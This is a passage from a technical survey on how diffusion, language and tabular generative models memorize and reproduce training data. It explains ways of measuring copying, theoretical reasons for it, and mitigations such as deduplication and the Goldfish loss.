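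Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, was more prone to reproduce its training images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted 23 images from it using only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. That rate of 2.3% is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, which covers 350,000 prompts and so includes many images that were duplicated less often. A second experiment allowed a better comparison by testing outliers, training images whose CLIP representations were unusually far from those of their neighbours. Imagen reproduced three of its 500 most unusual images, each of which occurred only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual.

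### Distance relative to other training images

No single distance threshold worked for identifying near-copies of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs with 50,000 training images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of the collection and generated about a million images. These models take no prompts, so the researchers compared every output with the training images. Even at a strict threshold of 0.05, almost all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes.

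They solved this by asking whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with other training images. For a generated image $\hat x$ and a training image $x$, they computed

$$\ell(\hat x,x;S)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{\alpha\cdot\text{mean}_{y\in S}\,\ell_2(\hat x,y)},$$

where $S$ contains the 50 training images closest to $\hat x$, and $\alpha=0.5$. In one of their examples, a generated blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other skies were about as close. A memorized picture was 0.07 from its original, while nearly all other training images were more than 0.2 away. If the neighbours' average distance is 0.07 for the sky and 0.2 for the memorized picture, the scores are about 1.7 and 0.7, so the true copy now ranks as the closer match. The method found 1,280 distinct training images, about 2.5% of the collection. Largely the same images came out of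 different models, as *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) notes.

A simpler version of this idea has become the standard measure in theoretical work. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, introduced it, and Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, adopted it. The relative distance ratio of a generated image $x$ is

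$$r(x)=\frac{\lVert x-x_{(1)}\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x_{(2)}\rVert_2},$$

where $x_{(1)}$ and $x_{(2)}$ are its nearest and second-nearest training images. The image counts as memorized if $r(x)<1/3$, and the memorization ratio is the share of generated images that meet this condition. Some papers, including *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025), use squared distances and a threshold of 1/9, which is the same test. The value of one third has no theoretical basis. According to Gu, Du and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues chose it because it agreed well with what people perceive as a copy.

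The memorization ratio was meant for experiments that compare whole models, such as finding the training-set size at which a diffusion model stops copying and starts producing new images. Yoon and colleagues argued that these two behaviours are mutually exclusive. Gu, Du and colleagues trained EDM, a strong image model of the time, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and tested 10,000 generated images from each version. With 1,000 training images and ten times the usual training, more than 90% of the outputs were copies. With all 50,000 images and the usual training, the ratio was zero.

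That zero may be consistent with the 1,280 CIFAR-10 images that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted. In that earlier study, they trained each model on only half the data and generated a hundred times as many images. Finding no copies among 10,000 outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or about 300 copies per million images.

The ratio also misses copies of duplicated images. If a training set contains the same photograph twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both, so its ratio is near one and it is counted as new. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates. So did Stable Diffusion's training set, and the images that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted from the model were mostly highly duplicated. Their own measure is less affected by duplicates because it averages over 50 neighbours.

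The opposite error occurs with isolated training images. The ratio measures relative closeness, so an output can count as memorized without being very similar to any training image. For example, it counts if the nearest training image is 0.1 away and the second-nearest is 0.35 away. How often this happens by chance depends on the number of dimensions. If training points are spread evenly around an unrelated output in $d$ dimensions, the probability of a ratio below one third is $3^{-d}$, which is one in nine for two dimensions and one in 59,049 for ten. Photographs vary in many ways, so chance matches are rare. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024) applies the same ratio to tables, which often have far fewer dimensions.

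A model can have a high memorization ratio even if it has copied few different images. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) points out that the ratio counts outputs, not the distinct training images they match, so a model that produced one training photograph a thousand times would score as high as one that produced a thousand training photographs once each.

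### Copy-detection embeddings

All the pixel-based measures fail if the copy is cropped, mirrored, shifted or recoloured. A copy-detection embedding is meant to ignore such changes. It is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and the network is trained to give similar lists to altered versions of one image and very different lists to different images. The most widely used is SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), which Pizzi, Roy and colleagues developed at Meta for content moderation and described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). It represents each image by 512 numbers. Researchers compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

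*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared SSCD with nine other ways of representing images. SSCD did best on the tests that used artificial copies, made for example by pasting an object from one picture into another. When half of an image came from another one, SSCD scored 99.9 out of 100 for retrieving the source, whereas CLIP scored 47.5. CLIP represents what a picture shows, so it can rate two unrelated photographs of a tiger as similar.

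A single embedding has trouble with an image that combines several sources. If a generated image contains a car copied from one photograph and a tree copied from another, the embedding has to place it close to both photographs to detect both copies. The two photographs must then also be fairly close to each other, although they share nothing. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues avoided this by comparing representations from a network called DINO piece by piece and using the best match. This method had the best average rank across all their tests, narrowly ahead of SSCD.

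They then measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies. They counted an output as replicated if it contained an object or background that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes. They drew 9,000 random captions from the training data, generated an image from each, and searched 12 million training images for the closest match. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, and they saw a lot of copying among these. Unexpectedly, none of the outputs matched the image whose caption was the prompt.

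This rate is about 60 times the share of captions from which Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted an image, even though they had picked the most duplicated images. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies defined a copy. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues required the whole picture to match almost pixel for pixel, while the other study also counted partial copies, such as the same sofa in a new room.

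The figure of 1.88% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the researchers searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, and so missed many possible sources. One output reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched. The figure could be too high because they did not confirm every match above 0.5, and because training captions contain phrases that trigger copies more often than a typical user's prompt might. For instance, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced a particular sofa about 20% of the time.

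A similarity of 0.5 also means different things for different collections. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested another diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its outputs reached similarities of up to 0.65, but the researchers found no copies when they inspected them by eye. The highest scores came from subjects such as theatre curtains and bananas, which look much the same from one photograph to the next.

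One study used the training set as its own baseline. It measured how similar random training images were to their closest match among the other training images, then checked whether generated images were closer to the training set than that. For a model trained on 300 celebrity portraits, nearly all the outputs were much closer. For a model trained on the full set of 30,000, the two distributions of similarity scores largely overlapped. This baseline plays a similar role to a held-out control, although duplicates in the training set raise it and can hide copying.

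### Verbatim, template and local memorization

The copied sofa shows that a model can reproduce part of an image while changing the rest. Researchers distinguish three cases, although they do not always use the terms in the same way:

- **Verbatim memorization** means that the model reproduces a whole training image almost perfectly.
- **Template memorization** means that it reproduces the layout and most of the content, but some fixed part varies. A typical example is a furnished room from a carpet shop's website, in which only the colour of the carpet changes.
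- **Local memorization** is the broader term for copying confined to one region of an image, such as a single object, while the rest can vary.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, first described template copies. They are hard to detect because many captions lead to many versions of the same picture, so the image that belongs to the prompt is often not the best match. Webster therefore searched the whole training set for each generated image $g_j$ and ignored the parts that vary:

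$$\min_{j,k}\,\lVert m\odot(\text{NN}_k(g_j)-g_j)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\text{NN}_k(g_j)$ is the $k$-th closest training image, and the mask $m$ is zero wherever the template varies and one elsewhere. Webster used a signal in the first denoising step to select candidate prompts, then counted three kinds of copies.

| Model | Deduplicated training set? | Exact copy of the prompt's own image | Exact copy of another training image | Template copy |
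|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Testing only for exact copies would make it look as if the later models had almost stopped copying. The template copies survived because an ordinary duplicate search does not match two images of the same room with different carpets, so both stay in the training set. The counts for DeepFloyd and Midjourney are probably too low, since Webster tested them only with prompts selected using Stable Diffusion 1. The test also missed some obvious copies that were slightly cropped or rescaled.

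Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues report in *Finding Dori* (2026) that SSCD does not measure template copying correctly. They count an image as replicated if its SSCD similarity to the original is above 0.7. This threshold works well for verbatim copies, whose similarity averaged 0.90, compared with 0.17 for images from prompts the model had not memorized.

*Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem lies more in the threshold than in the embedding. The researchers labelled 1,500 generated images by hand as verbatim copies, template copies or neither. With a threshold of 0.5, SSCD told template copies from new images with an accuracy of only 66%. But template copies almost always scored higher than new images, and a better threshold would have caught 99% of them with 1% false alarms. The test was fairly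 easy, because it compared each output with only 498 images known to be memorized. A search through billions of images would produce many more chance matches.

Even with the right threshold, a single score for the whole image does not show which part the model copied. That matters because a copied wall is usually harmless, but a copied artwork or face may not be. Di, Lu and colleagues therefore developed FB-Mem, a foreground-background metric. A segmentation program separates the main subject from the background in both the generated and the training image. The metric then compares the full images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds, using a measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. If the full images are similar enough, the metric classifies the result as verbatim memorization. If not, it checks the foreground, and then the background.

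They used the metric to re-examine several published methods for removing memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of these methods eliminated more than 90% of the verbatim copies, so they would have passed a whole-image test. Background copying also fell sharply, but the methods left foreground copying, which is the kind most likely to involve a protected work or a real person.

Using the metric, Di, Lu and colleagues also found that one prompt can reproduce many training images. When they generated 20 images per prompt, some prompts produced copies of up to 17 different originals. A test that compares each output only with the training image paired with its prompt would miss most of these. FB-Mem still divides each image into only two regions, so it cannot pick out a copied lamp in an otherwise new room. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead estimates a map of the copied area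 from the model's behaviour in the last denoising steps.

### Newer image models

The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen describe models from 2022, and there is much less evidence about their successors. Di, Lu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 the 500 prompts known to trigger copies in version 1.4 and found little copying. They acknowledge that the newer model may have memorized different images that other prompts would trigger, so this is weak evidence that it memorizes less. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, version 1.4 is still the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. They attribute this partly to developers now removing more duplicates from the data before training.

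Some recent image generators predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, instead of using diffusion. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) tested three families of these models with membership inference. In all three, the strongest attacks worked better on larger models, and on the largest model in one family they were almost always right. This shows that the models retain traces of their training images, but not that they would reproduce them.

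*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes a method that needs no prompts, which could make newer models easier to test. The method starts with any image, adds a lot of noise, has the model remove it, and repeats this thousands of times. Most pictures change from one cycle to the next, but a memorized image tends to return. One run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then on a room with a white couch. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping websites, which use them to display different artworks. Somepalli and colleagues had already traced the same two scenes to duplicated training images in 2023, so the method had found real copies without access to the training data. Sharma and Martiniani demonstrated it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a small CIFAR-10 model.

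## Why generative models copy: the optimal denoiser, duplication and capacity

A diffusion model that minimized its training loss perfectly would output only its training examples. Real models mostly produce new images because they fall short of that minimum, and they copy more as they get closer to it. A language model that minimized its training loss perfectly would similarly reproduce its training text, but most of what researchers know about copying in text comes from experiments.

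### The optimal denoiser

Dividing the noising equation by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ puts it in a simpler form, $z=x+\sigma\epsilon$, where $x$ is a clean training example, $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Suppose the training set contains $N$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the network receives a noisy input $z$. Any of the examples could have produced $z$, given the right noise, but those close to $z$ are more likely to have done so. The network has to give one estimate $D(z)$ that covers all these cases, and its expected squared error at $z$ is proportional to

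$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-x_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\lVert D(z)-x_n\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(z)$ to zero gives the best possible estimate, which is a weighted average of the training examples:

$$D^*(z,\sigma)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n x_n,\qquad w_n=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert z-x_n\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\left(-\lVert z-x_m\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

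This function is the optimal denoiser. Gu, Du and colleagues also show that the training loss equals a weighted average of the network's squared distance from this optimum, plus a constant. Reducing the training loss therefore moves the network closer, on average, to the function that copies training data.

Suppose a table has a single column, age, and two records, 40 and 60. If the denoiser receives the noisy value 55, it gives 60 $e^{100/\sigma^2}$ times the weight it gives 40. For comparison, the last column below gives the best estimate for someone who knew the whole population, assuming ages follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10.

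| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weight on 40 | Weight on 60 | Optimal estimate from the two records | Best estimate for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| 2 | about 0% | about 100% | 60.0 | 54.8 |

With a lot of noise, the two denoisers give almost the same output, because the input contains little information and both return roughly the average. With little noise, the population denoiser leaves 55 nearly unchanged, whereas the optimal denoiser for the two records moves it to the nearer record.

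As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the weight on the nearest training example approaches one. Gu, Du and colleagues conclude that if a network matches the optimal denoiser exactly and the sampler follows the reverse process exactly, every output is a training example. In the age table, every run would end at 40 or 60, depending on the starting noise. An example that occurs $k$ times in the training set contributes $k$ identical terms to the average, so its total weight is $k$ times that of a single copy.

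*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* applies this result to the table generator TabSyn, which runs diffusion on numerical codes for the rows. Under the same ideal conditions, TabSyn would generate only the codes of training rows. In practice many of its rows are new, and the paper suggests several reasons. Training may stop short of the optimum, or the network may be too small to represent it. The decoder, which turns codes back into rows, also introduces some randomness, so an exact copy of a code may not produce an exact copy of the row. But the decoder could also increase copying, because a categorical column has only a few possible values and a slightly wrong code may still decode to the original category.

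### Why most outputs are new

Limited capacity is one reason a denoiser may not copy its training images. To copy them, it has to store the images themselves, which takes much more capacity than storing their labels. An ImageNet label, chosen from 1,000 classes, contains about 10 bits of information, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. Gu, Du and colleagues note that an image classifier with fewer than 25 million parameters can memorize almost all the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. EDM, with about 56 million parameters, produced no detectable copies after training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

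To find the limit, Gu, Du and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and estimated the largest subset for which about 90% of the outputs were copies. For their standard network, this was about 1,000 images. Making the network 2.5 times as wide raised the limit to about 5,000. Adding layers had a smaller effect, and the limit fell again past a certain depth. Smaller images were easier to memorize, and shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels raised the limit from about 1,000 to about 8,000. Even an 8 × 8 colour image has 192 values, more than a row in many tables, so tables might be easy to memorize too.

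How much a model copies also depends on its architecture. With the same 1,000 training images, one common network design copied in more than 90% of its outputs and another in about 45%. Kamb and Ganguli proposed an explanation in 2024. Many image networks estimate each pixel mainly from the area around it and apply the same rule across the image. These networks can't easily compute the optimal denoiser, which compares whole images, and may instead combine local details from different training images. Gu, Du and colleagues note that this explanation does not fully describe networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image.

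Even a network that is large enough to copy does not do so straight away. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. Networks with 4 million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. They began copying after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs. Stopping training after the images become good but before copying begins gives a model that generates good new images. By the same arithmetic, a model trained on fewer than about 330 photographs starts copying before its images are good.

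Repetition alone does not explain when copying begins. In most of these runs, each step used 512 photographs, and copying began once each photograph had been used about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the set. But Bonnaire and colleagues also ran a version in which every step used the whole training set. After the same number of steps, each example had been used equally often in small and large sets, yet copying still began later in the larger set.

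Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions before jagged ones. In the age example at low noise, the population denoiser's estimate rises gradually with the input, while the optimal denoiser for the two records jumps from 40 to 60 as the input passes 50. A network learns something like the gradual rise first and needs far more training to fit the jump. With more training examples, the optimal denoiser becomes more irregular and takes longer to fit.

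Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same pattern mathematically for a simplified two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. The features it learns quickly do not depend on the size of the training set, but the time it needs to learn the rest grows in proportion to that size. If there are more training examples than parameters, the network cannot represent the optimal denoiser well enough to copy, however long it trains. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) had studied this threshold in the same type of network.

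The figure of 300 steps per photograph applies only to this setup. Wider networks learned faster and began to copy proportionally sooner, but even the largest had only 16 million parameters, far fewer than Stable Diffusion. Most developers also use a different optimization method, Adam, which reaches both stages in far fewer steps. Other training choices can also keep a network away from the optimum. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) argues that large learning rates do this, and in Gu, Du and colleagues' experiments, a strong penalty on large weights cut the share of copies from 92% to about 1%.

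### Prompts and guidance

Labels can make a model copy images it would not otherwise reproduce. Gu, Du and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label, which contained no information about the picture. More than 65% of EDM's outputs were then copies, compared with none when they trained it without labels. Copying also increased when several images shared a random label. With 5,000 images and 1,000 such labels, copies rose from about 10% of outputs to over 90%.

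The formula for the optimal denoiser suggests why. For a labelled model, the weighted average includes only the training images with the given label. If only one image has that label, the best estimate is that image at every noise level, including pure noise. A caption that occurs with only one image can act as such a label. When Gu, Du and colleagues fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion's denoising network on 400 photographs, 22% of its outputs were copies if every photograph had the caption "a picture", and 47% if the caption also named the subject.

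Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, follow this effect through the generation process. They assume that the network makes the best possible predictions both with and without the prompt. At the first step, the input is pure noise. If the model has learned a training image and its caption well enough, the prompted estimate is already close to that image, $x^*$. The unprompted estimate is close to $\mu$, the average of all training images. With a guidance scale $g$, classifier-free guidance combines them into

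$$\hat x=\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu).$$

The guided estimate therefore overshoots. If a value in the compressed image is 0 on average and 0.2 in the training image, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives an estimate of 1.5.

This exaggerated estimate shapes the partly denoised image that the network receives at the next step. The network also makes its unprompted prediction from that image, so the prompt influences this prediction indirectly, and it too can move towards the training image. Once both predictions reach the training image, the difference between them is zero, so guidance adds nothing and the output is a copy without the overshoot.

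Kim and colleagues tested this account on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 captions from Webster's list of prompts that trigger copying. They generated 20 images per caption and counted a caption as memorized if at least one image had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the caption's training image. By this measure, 135 captions were memorized. For these captions, the prompted estimate was closer to the training image from the first step than it was for the other 311, and it stayed closer throughout. However, some of those 311 captions may also trigger memorized images, because Webster's list includes template copies, which often fall below the 0.7 threshold.

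Guidance is not necessary for copying. The CIFAR-10 models that reproduced training images without any prompt did not use it.

### Model size, repetition and context in text

An unconstrained language model would also minimize its loss on a finite training set by copying, giving each text a probability equal to its share of the set. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) use this hypothetical model as a benchmark in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Such a model would generate a passage with ten copies in the training set ten times as often as a passage with one.

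Real models generated all passages less often than the benchmark would, but the difference was much larger for rare passages. On average, a passage with ten copies in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. This relationship held for models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and for several sampling methods. Kandpal and colleagues did not determine its cause. Part of the cause may be that a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small increases multiply. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.9 to 0.95 makes a 50-token passage about 15 times as likely.

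Repeating one passage appears to increase copying more than training longer on the whole dataset. If the increase from one copy to ten followed a power law, doubling the number of copies would make the model generate a passage about eight times as often. Doubling the number of passes over the entire training set only tripled the frequency.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues instead prompted models with the actual openings of training passages. In the GPT-Neo family, the share of passages that could be extracted grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, of the number of copies in the training data and of the prefix length. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to this share. GPT-2 models, used as a control, showed no such growth with size, so better general prediction does not explain why larger GPT-Neo models yielded more passages.

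The 19 points come from the sample with extra repeated passages. In a random sample of the training set, the largest model, when given 950 tokens of context, completed 7% of passages and the smallest, given the same context, completed 4%.

The laws hold less well outside this family. The OPT models, which trained on an overlapping but deduplicated dataset, also memorized more as they grew. But the version with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. So a developer can't predict from size alone how much a new model will memorize. The T5 models, which are trained to fill in gaps in a text, reconstructed passages with about 140 copies more easily than some passages with more copies, because many of those with about 140 were mostly blank space.

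Memorization also depends on a passage's content. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that among passages with few copies, models memorized structurally complex ones less often. Among passages with many copies, small models had a slight tendency to memorize the complex ones more often.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate a model's total capacity in bits. They measure how much of a passage a model has memorized by how many fewer bits it needs to encode the passage than a reference model that represents general patterns. To exclude general patterns, they trained small GPT-style models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits that the model could only memorize.

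The amount memorized rose with the number of sequences, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so one random sequence takes up roughly 200 parameters. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

The constant depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, while an earlier study of factual knowledge found about 2. The constant is also a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

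If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for large models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on roughly 7,000 gigabytes of text, so it can have memorized only a small fraction. In their experiments with real text, models memorized small training sets and relied more on general patterns once the data exceeded their capacity. When the training set was large and contained no duplicates, the models completed training passages and unseen passages at almost the same rate. This supports their argument that a correct completion does not prove memorization.

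But a limit on how much a model can memorize in total doesn't stop it from memorizing a particular work. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could store about 250 billion bits. A novel of half a million characters takes 4 million bits even without compression, which is less than 0.002% of that capacity, so the model had ample room for the whole novels it memorized.

### When language models memorize

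In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied how the Pythia models memorize passages during training. They selected 128 sequences in four equal groups, based on whether the final model had memorized them and whether they occurred more than five times in the training data. At a series of checkpoints, they calculated how the model's loss on each sequence would change after an update from that sequence and after updates from other data.

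In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorized sequences fell below the loss on other sequences within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences. The model's score on a test of basic grammar levelled off around the same time.

Updates from other training data tended to undo what the model had learned of sequences with many copies, and repetition kept restoring it. Memorized sequences with few copies did not need this repetition, because updates from other data did little to strengthen or weaken their memorization. This may help explain why repeating one passage increases copying more than repeating the whole training set, which also repeats the interfering updates.

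The evidence comes from only 32 sequences per group. It also relies on simulated updates, because the original training run did not save everything needed for an exact calculation. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences on the published list of memorized text, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models generated good new images long before they began to copy, whereas Pythia did much of its memorizing while it was still learning basic grammar. But Bonnaire and colleagues tracked the share of all outputs that were copies, while Eichin and colleagues selected sequences that they already knew Pythia would memorize. A language model may memorize a few passages early without copying much overall, so stopping its training early may not prevent copying.

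### Causes shared by text, images and tables

Diffusion models and language models both reach their lowest training loss when they reproduce the training set. Most recent table generators are diffusion models or language models fine-tuned on rows, so this applies to them too. In images, text and tables, copying also increases when the training set is small relative to the model's capacity or when training continues longer. The TabSyn study found both effects in tables.

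The evidence on the effect of repeating training examples is strong for text and images but not for tables. The TabSyn study did not test this effect separately, and its measure, the relative distance ratio, does not detect copies of repeated examples.

Classifier-free guidance amplifies copying only in models that use it, but prompts and prefixes both narrow down the training examples that fit. A long prefix may match a single document, and an unusual caption may match a single photograph. A generator that produces whole table rows without any input has no such trigger for copying, but a request for rows in a particular category could act as one if very few training rows belong to that category.

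## Preventing memorization during training: deduplication, altered losses and privacy noise

Models copy repeated examples far more often than unique ones, so the first step is deduplication, which means removing the repeats before training. Developers can also change what a model learns from each example, or add enough noise to training that no single example has much influence. All of these methods reduce copying, but deduplication has almost no downside, while privacy noise can reduce a model's quality to that of models from several years earlier.

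### Deduplication

Most people who collect web text already remove identical documents, but many repeats remain. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times in C4, a web dataset whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. They built two tools to find repeats that such simple methods miss.

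The first tool finds passages that recur word for word. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the tool joins the whole dataset into one long string and sorts all its suffixes, the strings that run from any position to the end. The sorted list is called a suffix array. For "banana" it contains "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The repeated string "ana" begins two neighbouring entries, "ana" and "anana". The tool can therefore find every repeat in one pass down the list, and it cuts those of at least 50 tokens.

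The second tool looks for documents that are nearly the same, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. To avoid computing this for every pair, a method called MinHash turns each run into an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest numbers as the document's signature. Similar documents tend to have similar signatures. With Lee and colleagues' settings, two documents with Jaccard index $s$ become a candidate pair with probability

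$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}.$$

The tool then compares the candidates directly and treats them as duplicates if they differ in less than about a fifth of their tokens.

In C4, the first tool identified 7.18% of the tokens as part of repeated passages, and the second flagged 3.04% of the documents. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figures were 19.4% and 13.63%, partly because many sites publish the same agency reports.

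Lee and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 deduplicated with MinHash and one on C4 deduplicated with a suffix array. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. After one pass over the data, the share was 1.926% for the original, 0.189% with MinHash and 0.138% with the suffix array. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model or better, and training them took less compute because their training sets were smaller.

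Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models, so their result is not independent evidence, but they measured copying differently. They generated a million texts from each model and counted the distinct 400-character training passages in them. Deduplication reduced the count from 1,427,212 to 68,090. It also made two membership inference tests much weaker. A third, which compares the model's predictions with those of another language model, worked almost as well as before. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few passages a model trained on deduplicated data still copies are unusual, which would make them easier to recognize.

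Lee and colleagues did not look for harms from deduplication, but they mention two possible ones. A model may need repetition to learn facts, and deduplication may remove credits that recur across many documents while leaving the credited text.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports using a different fingerprinting method, SimHash, on web text in a 1.6-terabyte multilingual dataset, after exact duplicates had been removed. SimHash wrongly matched long documents because they share many common phrases. The team switched to suffix arrays for documents over 6,000 characters and found that repeats made up about 22% of the data on average.

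For images, developers compare embeddings from a network such as CLIP or SSCD and keep only one picture from each group whose embeddings are close enough. The measured benefit varies. When Carlini, Hayes and colleagues removed about 5,000 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained their models, the number of images they could extract fell only from 1,280 to 986. Deduplication may have had a larger effect on Stable Diffusion. Webster found that exact copies almost disappeared in version 2, which had a deduplicated training set, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

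### Why copying survives deduplication

One reason is that the search misses many near-duplicates. Changing one token alters up to five of a document's five-token runs, so small, scattered changes lower the Jaccard index quickly. The table applies Lee and colleagues' formula to two 100-token documents that differ only in a few widely spaced tokens.

| Tokens changed | Jaccard index | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
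|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1% |

With five changes, the two documents are still 95% the same, so a model trained on both is trained on almost the same text twice. The suffix array would detect such a pair only if the documents still shared an unbroken run of 50 tokens. The search misses template images for a similar reason.

Given the first 32 tokens of a document, the models that Lee and colleagues trained on deduplicated data still reproduced the continuation more often if the document had duplicates in the original dataset than if it had none. Lee and colleagues concluded that a stricter search for duplicates might be necessary.

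A language model can learn to complete a text word for word even if its training data contains no exact copy of that text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an experiment by Liu and colleagues that showed this. They replaced about 1.1 billion tokens of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training data with text made for the experiment, and the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word. Deduplication that removes only exact repeats would have had no copies of those sequences to remove.

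Models also memorize some examples that occur only once. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted strings of rare tokens in the same training run and measured how much the model revealed about them. Raising the number of occurrences from one to 16 only doubled the measured risk, so deduplication can't remove the half that was already present after a single occurrence.

### Varying the captions

An image model can also learn to link an unusual caption to a single training image, so that the caption leads it to reproduce that image. Somepalli and colleagues proposed in 2023 to weaken this link by using a captioning program to write several captions for each training image and picking one at random each time the image is used. They also tried replacing some captions with random ones, inserting random words into captions, and adding noise to the vectors that represent captions.

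This could work because, if a caption occurs with several images instead of one, the optimal denoiser's estimate at high noise is a mixture of them. But several detailed captions for one image may each still identify that image, and the method doesn't help models that take no prompt. Corrupting the captions more heavily also makes the model worse at connecting words with pictures. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, note that methods of this kind often reduce image quality.

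### The Goldfish loss

For text, one can leave the dataset alone and change the loss. A model that never learns to predict certain tokens of a passage has to guess when it reaches them, and one wrong guess usually takes it off the passage. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, turned this idea into the Goldfish loss:

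$$L=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The mask $G_i$ is 0 for about one token in $k$ and 1 for the rest, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included in the loss. The dropped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

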